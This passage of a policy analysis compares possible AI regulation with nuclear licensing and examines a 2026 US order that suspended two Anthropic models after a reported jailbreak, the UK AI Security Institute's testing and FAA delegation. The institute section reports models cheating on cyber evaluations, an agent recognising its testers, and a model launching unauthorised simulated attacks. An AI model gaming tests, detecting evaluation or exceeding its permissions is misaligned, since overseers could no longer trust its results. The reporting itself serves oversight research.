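The researchers then divided the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. The government database behind these figures attributes the increase to new safety rules, but also to designers' reactions to them, constant rework, poor planning and low morale, so the 72% does not measure the effect of regulation.

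A study of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that stops radioactive material from escaping, found that its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the rise came from safety staff and checks interfering with work on site. Roughly another 30% came from redesigns, some of which were also meant to improve safety. Most of the rest came from falling productivity that the rules did not directly require.

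The Institute for Progress applies the 30% to the whole plant between 1976 and 1988, but the estimate covers one building, whose direct costs were 3% to 4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. The institute also cites a 1980 study's estimate that new rules between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176%. Most of these rules came from the Atomic Energy Commission, so even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about the agency that Khanna wants to copy. Safety rules were clearly a major cause of rising costs, but the studies don't support a single percentage for the whole industry.

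Poor management was another cause. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of unproductive time, which had little to do with safety requirements. Vogtle 3 and 4 together cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion. According to Pielke, the Department of Energy blames unfinished engineering, late deliveries, inexperienced workers and parts that failed 40% to 80% of their tests. Regulation also contributed. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the reactor design, the commission's new rule on aircraft strikes forced the company to change the containment building.

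### Reactors in other countries

The United States stopped ordering reactors, but other countries kept building them. France completed its standard reactors of the late 1970s and early 1980s in 65 to 90 months, and Japan's averaged about 48 months. China produced no nuclear electricity until the early 1990s, but by 2025 it was generating 488 terawatt-hours a year, 62% of the American total. Chinese reactors cost about $5,180 per kilowatt in 1987, and the newest cost about $1,300, according to a 2025 study that Pielke cites.

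This differs from displacement, because a utility in Ohio could not build a reactor in China and send the power home. American customers used coal and gas instead. Many nuclear projects also failed under other regulators. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* counts 524 gigawatts of cancelled nuclear capacity worldwide, of which only 172 were in the United States.

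American nuclear output also kept growing for years without new orders. Between 1990 and 2003, the number of operable reactors fell from 112 to 104, but they produced 32% more electricity because operators kept them running for more of the year. This resembles the critics' claim that AI developers would get more out of existing data centres. But the gain had a limit. Reactors were already running at 88% of their capacity in 2003, and output has been flat since 2006.

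### Changes at the commission since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the commission to license advanced reactors more efficiently. In 2025, President Trump went further with executive orders that gave the White House budget office oversight of the commission's rules and set shorter licensing deadlines. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that these orders exposed the commission to political and industry pressure.

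There is some evidence for this. A representative of the Department of Government Efficiency told the commission's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense departments had tested, three people with knowledge of the meeting told E&E News (*DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear*). Trump also fired a commissioner, Christopher Hanson. House Democrats called the firing illegal and complained that the administration had pushed out senior staff (American Nuclear Society, *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE*, 2025). The new chair, Ho Nieh, denied in April 2026 that his agency was under attack (Portuondo, *'Not under attack'*, 2026).

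The commission has since proposed a faster process for microreactors, which it would define by radiological risk and the amount of fuel on site. California and other states oppose the proposal as a threat to safety and the environment, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Attempt to Expedite Microreactors* (2026). The commission is also losing many staff while its workload grows, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

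It is too early to know whether the reforms will make reactors cheaper. South Korea's faster projects took 50 to 58 months, so even at that pace a full-size reactor begun in 2026 would not open before about 2030. The reforms affected the agency much sooner. Supporters of an AI regulator modelled on the NRC should expect a hostile president to weaken it within a year or two, even if its staff are excellent.

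### What each side can take from the commission

The commission had engineers, inspectors and the legal power to keep a reactor switched off. It and its predecessor helped make reactors so slow and expensive to build that utilities stopped wanting them. It rarely needed to refuse a licence. As regulators learned about new dangers, they wrote rules against them, as the public would want, and complying with those rules made reactors more expensive. This is good evidence that a technical agency can slow a powerful industry.

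The commission's record is also good evidence that regulation can do too much harm. Reason blames the commission for additional deaths from pollution and higher greenhouse gas emissions, because utilities burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. The size of that harm depends on how many of the cancelled reactors utilities would have built under easier rules. Demand was growing slowly, so they certainly would not have built all of them. Stricter rules may also have prevented accidents, and as the Cato Institute admits, nobody knows whether they were worth it.

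An AI agency could avoid one of the commission's mistakes. Pielke proposes requiring regulators to find a substantial hazard before they change the design of a plant under construction. An AI regulator could set its requirements before a training run starts and change them midway only if someone discovered a serious danger. The developer would know what it had to do, but the rules might be out of date by the time the model was ready.

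### Differences between reactors and AI models

| | Reactors | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 4 to 17 years | Weeks or months of pre-training |
| New rules midway | Workers may have to tear out concrete and pipes | Developers can often retrain the model or add safeguards |
| Waiting for approval | The plant earns nothing | The chips can serve customers or train another model |
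| Copying | Every reactor needs its own site and equipment | Anyone with the weights can copy the model |
| Foreign supply | Americans can't buy electricity from China | Americans can use models from China |
| Demand | Growth slowed after 1974 | Growing quickly |
| Alternatives | Coal and gas plants make the same electricity | Older models can't do all the same work |

Most of these differences suggest that licensing would slow AI models less than it slowed reactors. A utility waiting for its operating licence had billions of dollars tied up in a plant with no other use, while an AI developer could keep earning money from its chips during the wait. Strong demand would also give developers a reason to pay for compliance, whereas utilities with falling sales forecasts were already looking for projects to cancel. And if an agency delayed American models, customers could turn to foreign ones,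 which they could not do with electricity. But AI models become outdated much faster than reactors, so a two-year delay could take up most of a model's useful life and only a small part of a reactor's.

The comparison with reactors fits data centres better than it fits models. Like a reactor, a data centre needs a site, a grid connection and a lot of borrowed money before it earns anything. If regulators stopped an owner from opening a finished $10 billion site for a year, interest at 10% would cost about $1 billion, and the chips would be a year closer to being obsolete.

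## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two frontier AI models off the market in one evening by sending their developer a letter. It used an existing export law and needed no new agency, although lawyers doubt that the law gave it this power. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission slowed reactor building over many years by adding requirements.

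### From release to shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It called for a voluntary system in which developers could show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

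A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who defend software against attacks.

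The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online.

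Three days later, security leaders at companies including Nvidia and Adobe asked the administration to lift the restrictions, which they said made it harder to prevent cyberattacks (Kachwala, *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models*). On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

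### The Amazon report

The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned Amazon had found the jailbreak, and Anthropic later confirmed this. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

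Anthropic called the vulnerabilities simple and said other public models could find them too. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had identified the same ones. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration. If these results are right, keeping Fable 5 from China's military would not have denied it this ability.

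Officials still had reason to worry. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a broad enough jailbreak could give anyone the hacking capabilities that Anthropic reserved for its partners. Anthropic said that nobody had found such a "universal" jailbreak, but that somebody probably would eventually. It had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a small bypass would expose only harmless behaviour. On this view, Amazon's bypass had exposed nothing harmful, but an official could reasonably have seen it as a sign that worse ones would follow.

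Outsiders could check very little of this. They could read the letter after Bloomberg published it on 16 June, but the government did not publish its technical evidence. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Its later post names the models it tested but does not include Amazon's report, the prompts or the code, so nobody could use it to repeat the comparison. Independent researchers could not test Fable 5 while it was offline.

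Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the missing information on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked to see the technical evaluations, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem before the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's answer to the last question, which is that the company failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

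In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order came from "our evaluation of the risks", not from a phone call by Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has described their view accurately, it is hard to see how CAISI's work supported the order, unless the researchers changed their minds or officials were worried about something else.

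Semafor also reports a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. This concern fits the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does, but it does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Fable 5, which was already open to the public.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had said could find the same vulnerabilities, so the fix probably did little to limit what an attacker could achieve.

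### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets the bureau require a company to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk of the models being diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he gave no facts to support it.

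Export law mostly concerns goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but a frontier model usually stays on its developer's servers while people around the world send it questions. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this mismatch. The regulations also treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code, and according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

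Mayer Brown gives further reasons for doubt. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the bureau advised that using software over the cloud is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the bureau lacks that authority now. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreigner.

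The government's best argument is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. Access can therefore transfer some of a model's abilities without transferring its weights. But Harvard Law Review notes that the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source. Distillation is therefore a weak reason to think the existing law already covered Fable 5, though it is a good reason for Congress to extend the law. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres avoids this problem because it requires a licence for the chips, which do cross a border.

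Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for an injunction to stop. The right to sue is therefore a weak check on orders this short, since the models can be back online before a judge decides whether the order was lawful.

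### The terms of Anthropic's return

Spencer Fane and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) both report that Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change".

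Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. Its own staff would work with the testers. It also promised to share information on serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government research. The company says some of this continues nearly two years of cooperation on testing, so not all of it resulted from the order.

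Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for bringing the controls back and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also binds only Anthropic. Other developers could not tell from it which capabilities or jailbreaks would lead to a similar order.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

The government treated OpenAI less harshly. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

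The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Altman wrote that a required period for expert testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to SmarterX.

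Altman's distinction is a good one, because testers can look for dangerous flaws without deciding which companies may buy the product. When officials choose the customers, they influence competition in every industry that uses the model, since approved companies get the best tools first. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted only 13 days, so it probably did little lasting damage to anyone left out. If a preview ran for six months, a startup left off the list might lose its market to an approved rival.

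OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July after further tests by CAISI. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The White House denied approving anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models.

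This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony about a week later. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that knows this cannot treat a request as purely voluntary. But OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order does not explain all of its cooperation.

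In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime". They also quote Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later criticised the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. He complains of an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. These criticisms support the claim that regulating AI concentrates power in officials' hands, but these officials already had the power, or at least acted as if they did, before Congress had created any AI agency.

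### Deployment and development

The June order is the clearest evidence that governments do not have to understand frontier AI to stop it. Lutnick got Fable 5 switched off without settling the technical argument about jailbreaks, because Anthropic was subject to American law and the penalties were large enough to make it obey.

The order is much weaker evidence that a government can stop development. It restricted who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones, and American employees could keep using the restricted models for research. Foreign employees lost access to them for two weeks, which may have slowed some projects, but no public evidence shows by how much. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its research for the full 18 days, it would have lost about a seventh of a doubling in the time horizon, assuming the time horizon doubles every four months.

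In the longer term, repeated orders could shift business away from American developers without slowing AI as a whole, if foreign customers move to models that Washington cannot switch off. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needs its own AI, according to Sobhan. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such unpredictable decisions confuse markets and are bad for investors.

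### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court against the government when the letter arrived. Earlier in 2026, the government had moved to put the company on a supply-chain blacklist because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. In late June, their separate cases in federal courts in Washington and California were still unresolved.

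Chatham House treats the June order as the latest development in this dispute, but the public record does not establish that officials were punishing Anthropic. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon and still had to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about the capabilities of both companies' models. They treated Anthropic more harshly, but its model, unlike OpenAI's, was already public.

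In September, Lutnick said that the administration now trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," he said, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He may have meant that the company had fixed a real security problem, or that it had stopped resisting him. Without published criteria, an outsider cannot tell which, and other developers may conclude that it is in their interest to stay on good terms with the administration.

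### The White House accord and the new task force

The administration then relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit describes the accord as legally unenforceable, so a company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, but not a fine.

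On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). A president can ask such a body to coordinate the government's work on AI, but only Congress could give it its own licensing power. The appointment did not take away the export powers that Lutnick had used in June.

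### Discretion under a statutory agency

Anthropic objected to the June order but not to the idea that a government may block a dangerous model. It wants any such decision to go through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Opponents of an AI agency would reply that a permanent body with a legal mandate would use its powers more often than a commerce secretary who has to stretch export law.

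Both views could be right, depending on the statute. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophe for a suspension, and Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would fall far short of that standard. If Anthropic had demanded a hearing under that Act, officials would have had to produce any stronger evidence they had. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead widen officials' discretion, because its sponsors mention no comparable limits on the new department.

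A statute would also put the power to halt a model on firmer legal ground. In June, the government had to present a safety concern as an export concern, and it could be sued over whether the law applied. An agency with clear authority would avoid these problems and could restrict Americans' access to a model as easily as foreigners'. This would be an improvement if the model were dangerous, but a serious loss of protection if officials were mistaken or wanted to hurt a company.

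Published criteria would help less if the important ones were secret. Trump's executive order told agencies to create a classified process for deciding which models have advanced cyber capabilities. The government has good reasons not to publish a list of the attacks that worry it most. But without seeing the test, developers cannot know in advance whether their models will pass, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply it equally. A judge or an independent panel with security clearance could check whether they do without revealing the test's contents.

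The more important choice may be whether a new law replaces the old powers or adds to them. Kessler testified that letters like the one to Anthropic do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences. If Congress created a careful licensing agency but left this route open, an administration in a hurry could avoid the agency. Anthropic's draft bill would apparently close the route by leaving suspensions to a judge. That would have made the June order slower and harder to obtain, which is a real drawback in an emergency, but the government would have had to explain itself before millions of people lost access.

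## The UK AI Security Institute and whether governments can acquire expertise

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best available evidence on whether governments can learn enough to oversee frontier AI. Its researchers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, but cannot stop a company from releasing one. US Commerce Secretary Lutnick, by contrast, had the power to take two AI models offline in June 2026 but published no technical evidence for doing so.

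### How Britain built the institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. Six months later it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its progress reports. By July 2026 it had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the science department that housed it.

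The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public supercomputers, which it needs because testing a model thoroughly takes a lot of computing power. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Normal civil service pay would make it almost impossible to hire AI researchers, so the AI Security Institute adds a technical allowance to the basic salary. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offers £145,000 (about $195,000) at the highest grade, including a £70,395 allowance. But The Star reports that many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some describe the work as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't expect to stay for a whole career.

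Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI and previously led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining.

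Britain had some advantages that other governments lack, including the prime minister's personal support and a large pool of AI researchers in London. But it built the team in less than three years, at a tiny cost by the industry's standards. So a government can hire people who understand frontier AI, at least for a team of this size.

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous to release to the public. Companies have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, so an independent check was valuable. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its results six days after the announcement.

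The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests in which a model has to find hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the researchers estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. They gave each of the leading models ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its attempts, and it finished 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment.

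A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model. It completed the company network attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). These samples are small, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%. If the two versions were equally good at the company network attack, a gap as large as that between the earlier version's three successes and the newer version's six would still arise by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

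The institute also measures what models do without being asked. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An official could use such a comparison without understanding how either model works.

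### What the tests leave open

The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests therefore showed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The researchers could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

A low score would not have shown that the model was safe either. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. The institute has since warned that low-budget tests can understate the danger and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator that approved models for scoring low would need to know how much an attacker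 could afford to spend.

The models can also make the tests unreliable. The AI Security Institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another experiment, an AI agent inside a sealed test environment identified the institute and one of its staff. An agent that can do this could probably also recognise when it is being tested, as models increasingly do.

The institute depends on the companies for much of what it knows. Its researchers are not told how companies train their best models, according to The Star, although the institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches. It probably gets some private briefings but not the full training records, so it has to judge a model mostly from the outside.

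The companies can also refuse to provide a model at all. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. It was the first major model a company had withheld from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations got access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month, a British official confirmed that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

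By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute kept its expertise in September, but its staff had much less to apply it to without the models.

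Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the institute does not approve or ban models. It shares its findings with the developer, who can fix the problem or release the model anyway. The Star describes a case in which testers broke through the safeguards on a new ChatGPT model in about six hours and reported the weakness to OpenAI. Companies often respond to these reports because they don't want criminals to find the same weakness.

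### The American and European bodies

CAISI, the American counterpart, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and has since changed the name again to include "Super Intelligence". Its budget is $11 million, and the administration has requested $28 million for 2027, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency it is part of. The British institute has about eight times CAISI's current budget at current exchange rates. It also has more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

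CAISI is more active than these figures suggest. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give it models with some or all safeguards removed, and it can test them in classified settings. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI models to do what people intend).

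CAISI's problem is political. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and officials were concerned about his ties to the company even though he had given up his shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The reported ban was apparently incomplete, because CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models. By November it had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)), and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

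CAISI also has two jobs that may conflict. It tests American models for dangers, and NIST expects it to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role before Congress split it up.

The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. It is part of the European Commission, which said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. They include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and much of their work has nothing to do with frontier models. Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission can demand documents from the developer, test the model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide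 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It has to investigate and hear the company's side before imposing a fine, so a few months is too short to judge how well it uses its powers. Even its strongest order would only take a model off the European market, and the developer could keep training in California.

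| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 125 of all kinds (2025) |
| Annual budget | £66 million | $11 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right to demand it |
| Power to restrict a model | None | None | Yes, within the EU |
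| Since August 2026 | Lost and regained access to some new models | Works alongside a voluntary testing framework that the White House has not published | Commission can enforce the rules for frontier models |

The unpublished framework is the one Trump's June order called for. The White House finished it in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

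### Why expertise and authority sit in different bodies

A government can set up a research team much faster than it can pass a law. Sunak only had to decide to create the British institute and fund it. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and another two years had to pass before the Commission could enforce its rules on frontier models.

Voluntary access also works better when the tester has no power to punish. A company may hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if the worst result is an awkward report, but it would be more careful if the tester could fine it or block the release. Britain would therefore risk losing some cooperation if it made the institute a regulator, unless the law also required companies to provide their models. Such a law would still be hard to enforce against a company that had not released its model in Britain.

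The drawback of this separation was clear in June. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, but that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision. The president's advisers and several business leaders had more influence. On this account, the American government had people who understood the model, but the officials with the power to act had no duty to listen to them.

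British ministers have a different problem, which is enforcement. In October, Narayan told developers, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he could not make them obey. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, complained that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

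A regulator that lacks experts can use outside ones. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent specialists to evaluate a model, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on private assessors. The American aviation regulator has gone further by letting manufacturers' employees do much of its work.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of a new airliner itself. Since 2009 it has let Boeing run a unit of its own employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft better than any outsider could, but they have to report problems that may cost their employer a lot of money.

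Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

The *Joint Authorities Technical Review*, published in October 2019 by a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people, while Boeing's internal unit had about 1,500. The office had very little time to check each person's work, so the FAA relied on Boeing to point out what was important.

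The House Transportation Committee's report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. He called the result "catastrophic". The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

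The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. More experts would not have helped in those cases, because the agency's specialists had already seen the problem.

Although other inquiries blamed delegation, a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

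Congress therefore reformed the system instead of abolishing it. Under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the people a manufacturer appoints to act on the agency's behalf, and the company's managers may not interfere with their work. The agency cannot delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing had made its unit more independent, but that employees who raised concerns could still face retaliation.

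The danger for AI is greatest where the company being checked chooses or pays the person who checks it. The British institute avoids this because its testers are civil servants, even if some used to work for developers and may do so again. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would work for separate firms, so they would be under less pressure than Boeing's employees, but each developer would still choose its own assessors. The FAA's experience also shows that a regulator needs enough specialists of its own to know which questions to ask. Aviation engineers already knew that relying on one sensor was dangerous, and the FAA could have acted on this if it had understood what MCAS did. AI evaluators often lack that kind of established knowledge.

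### What developers knew in the summer of 2026

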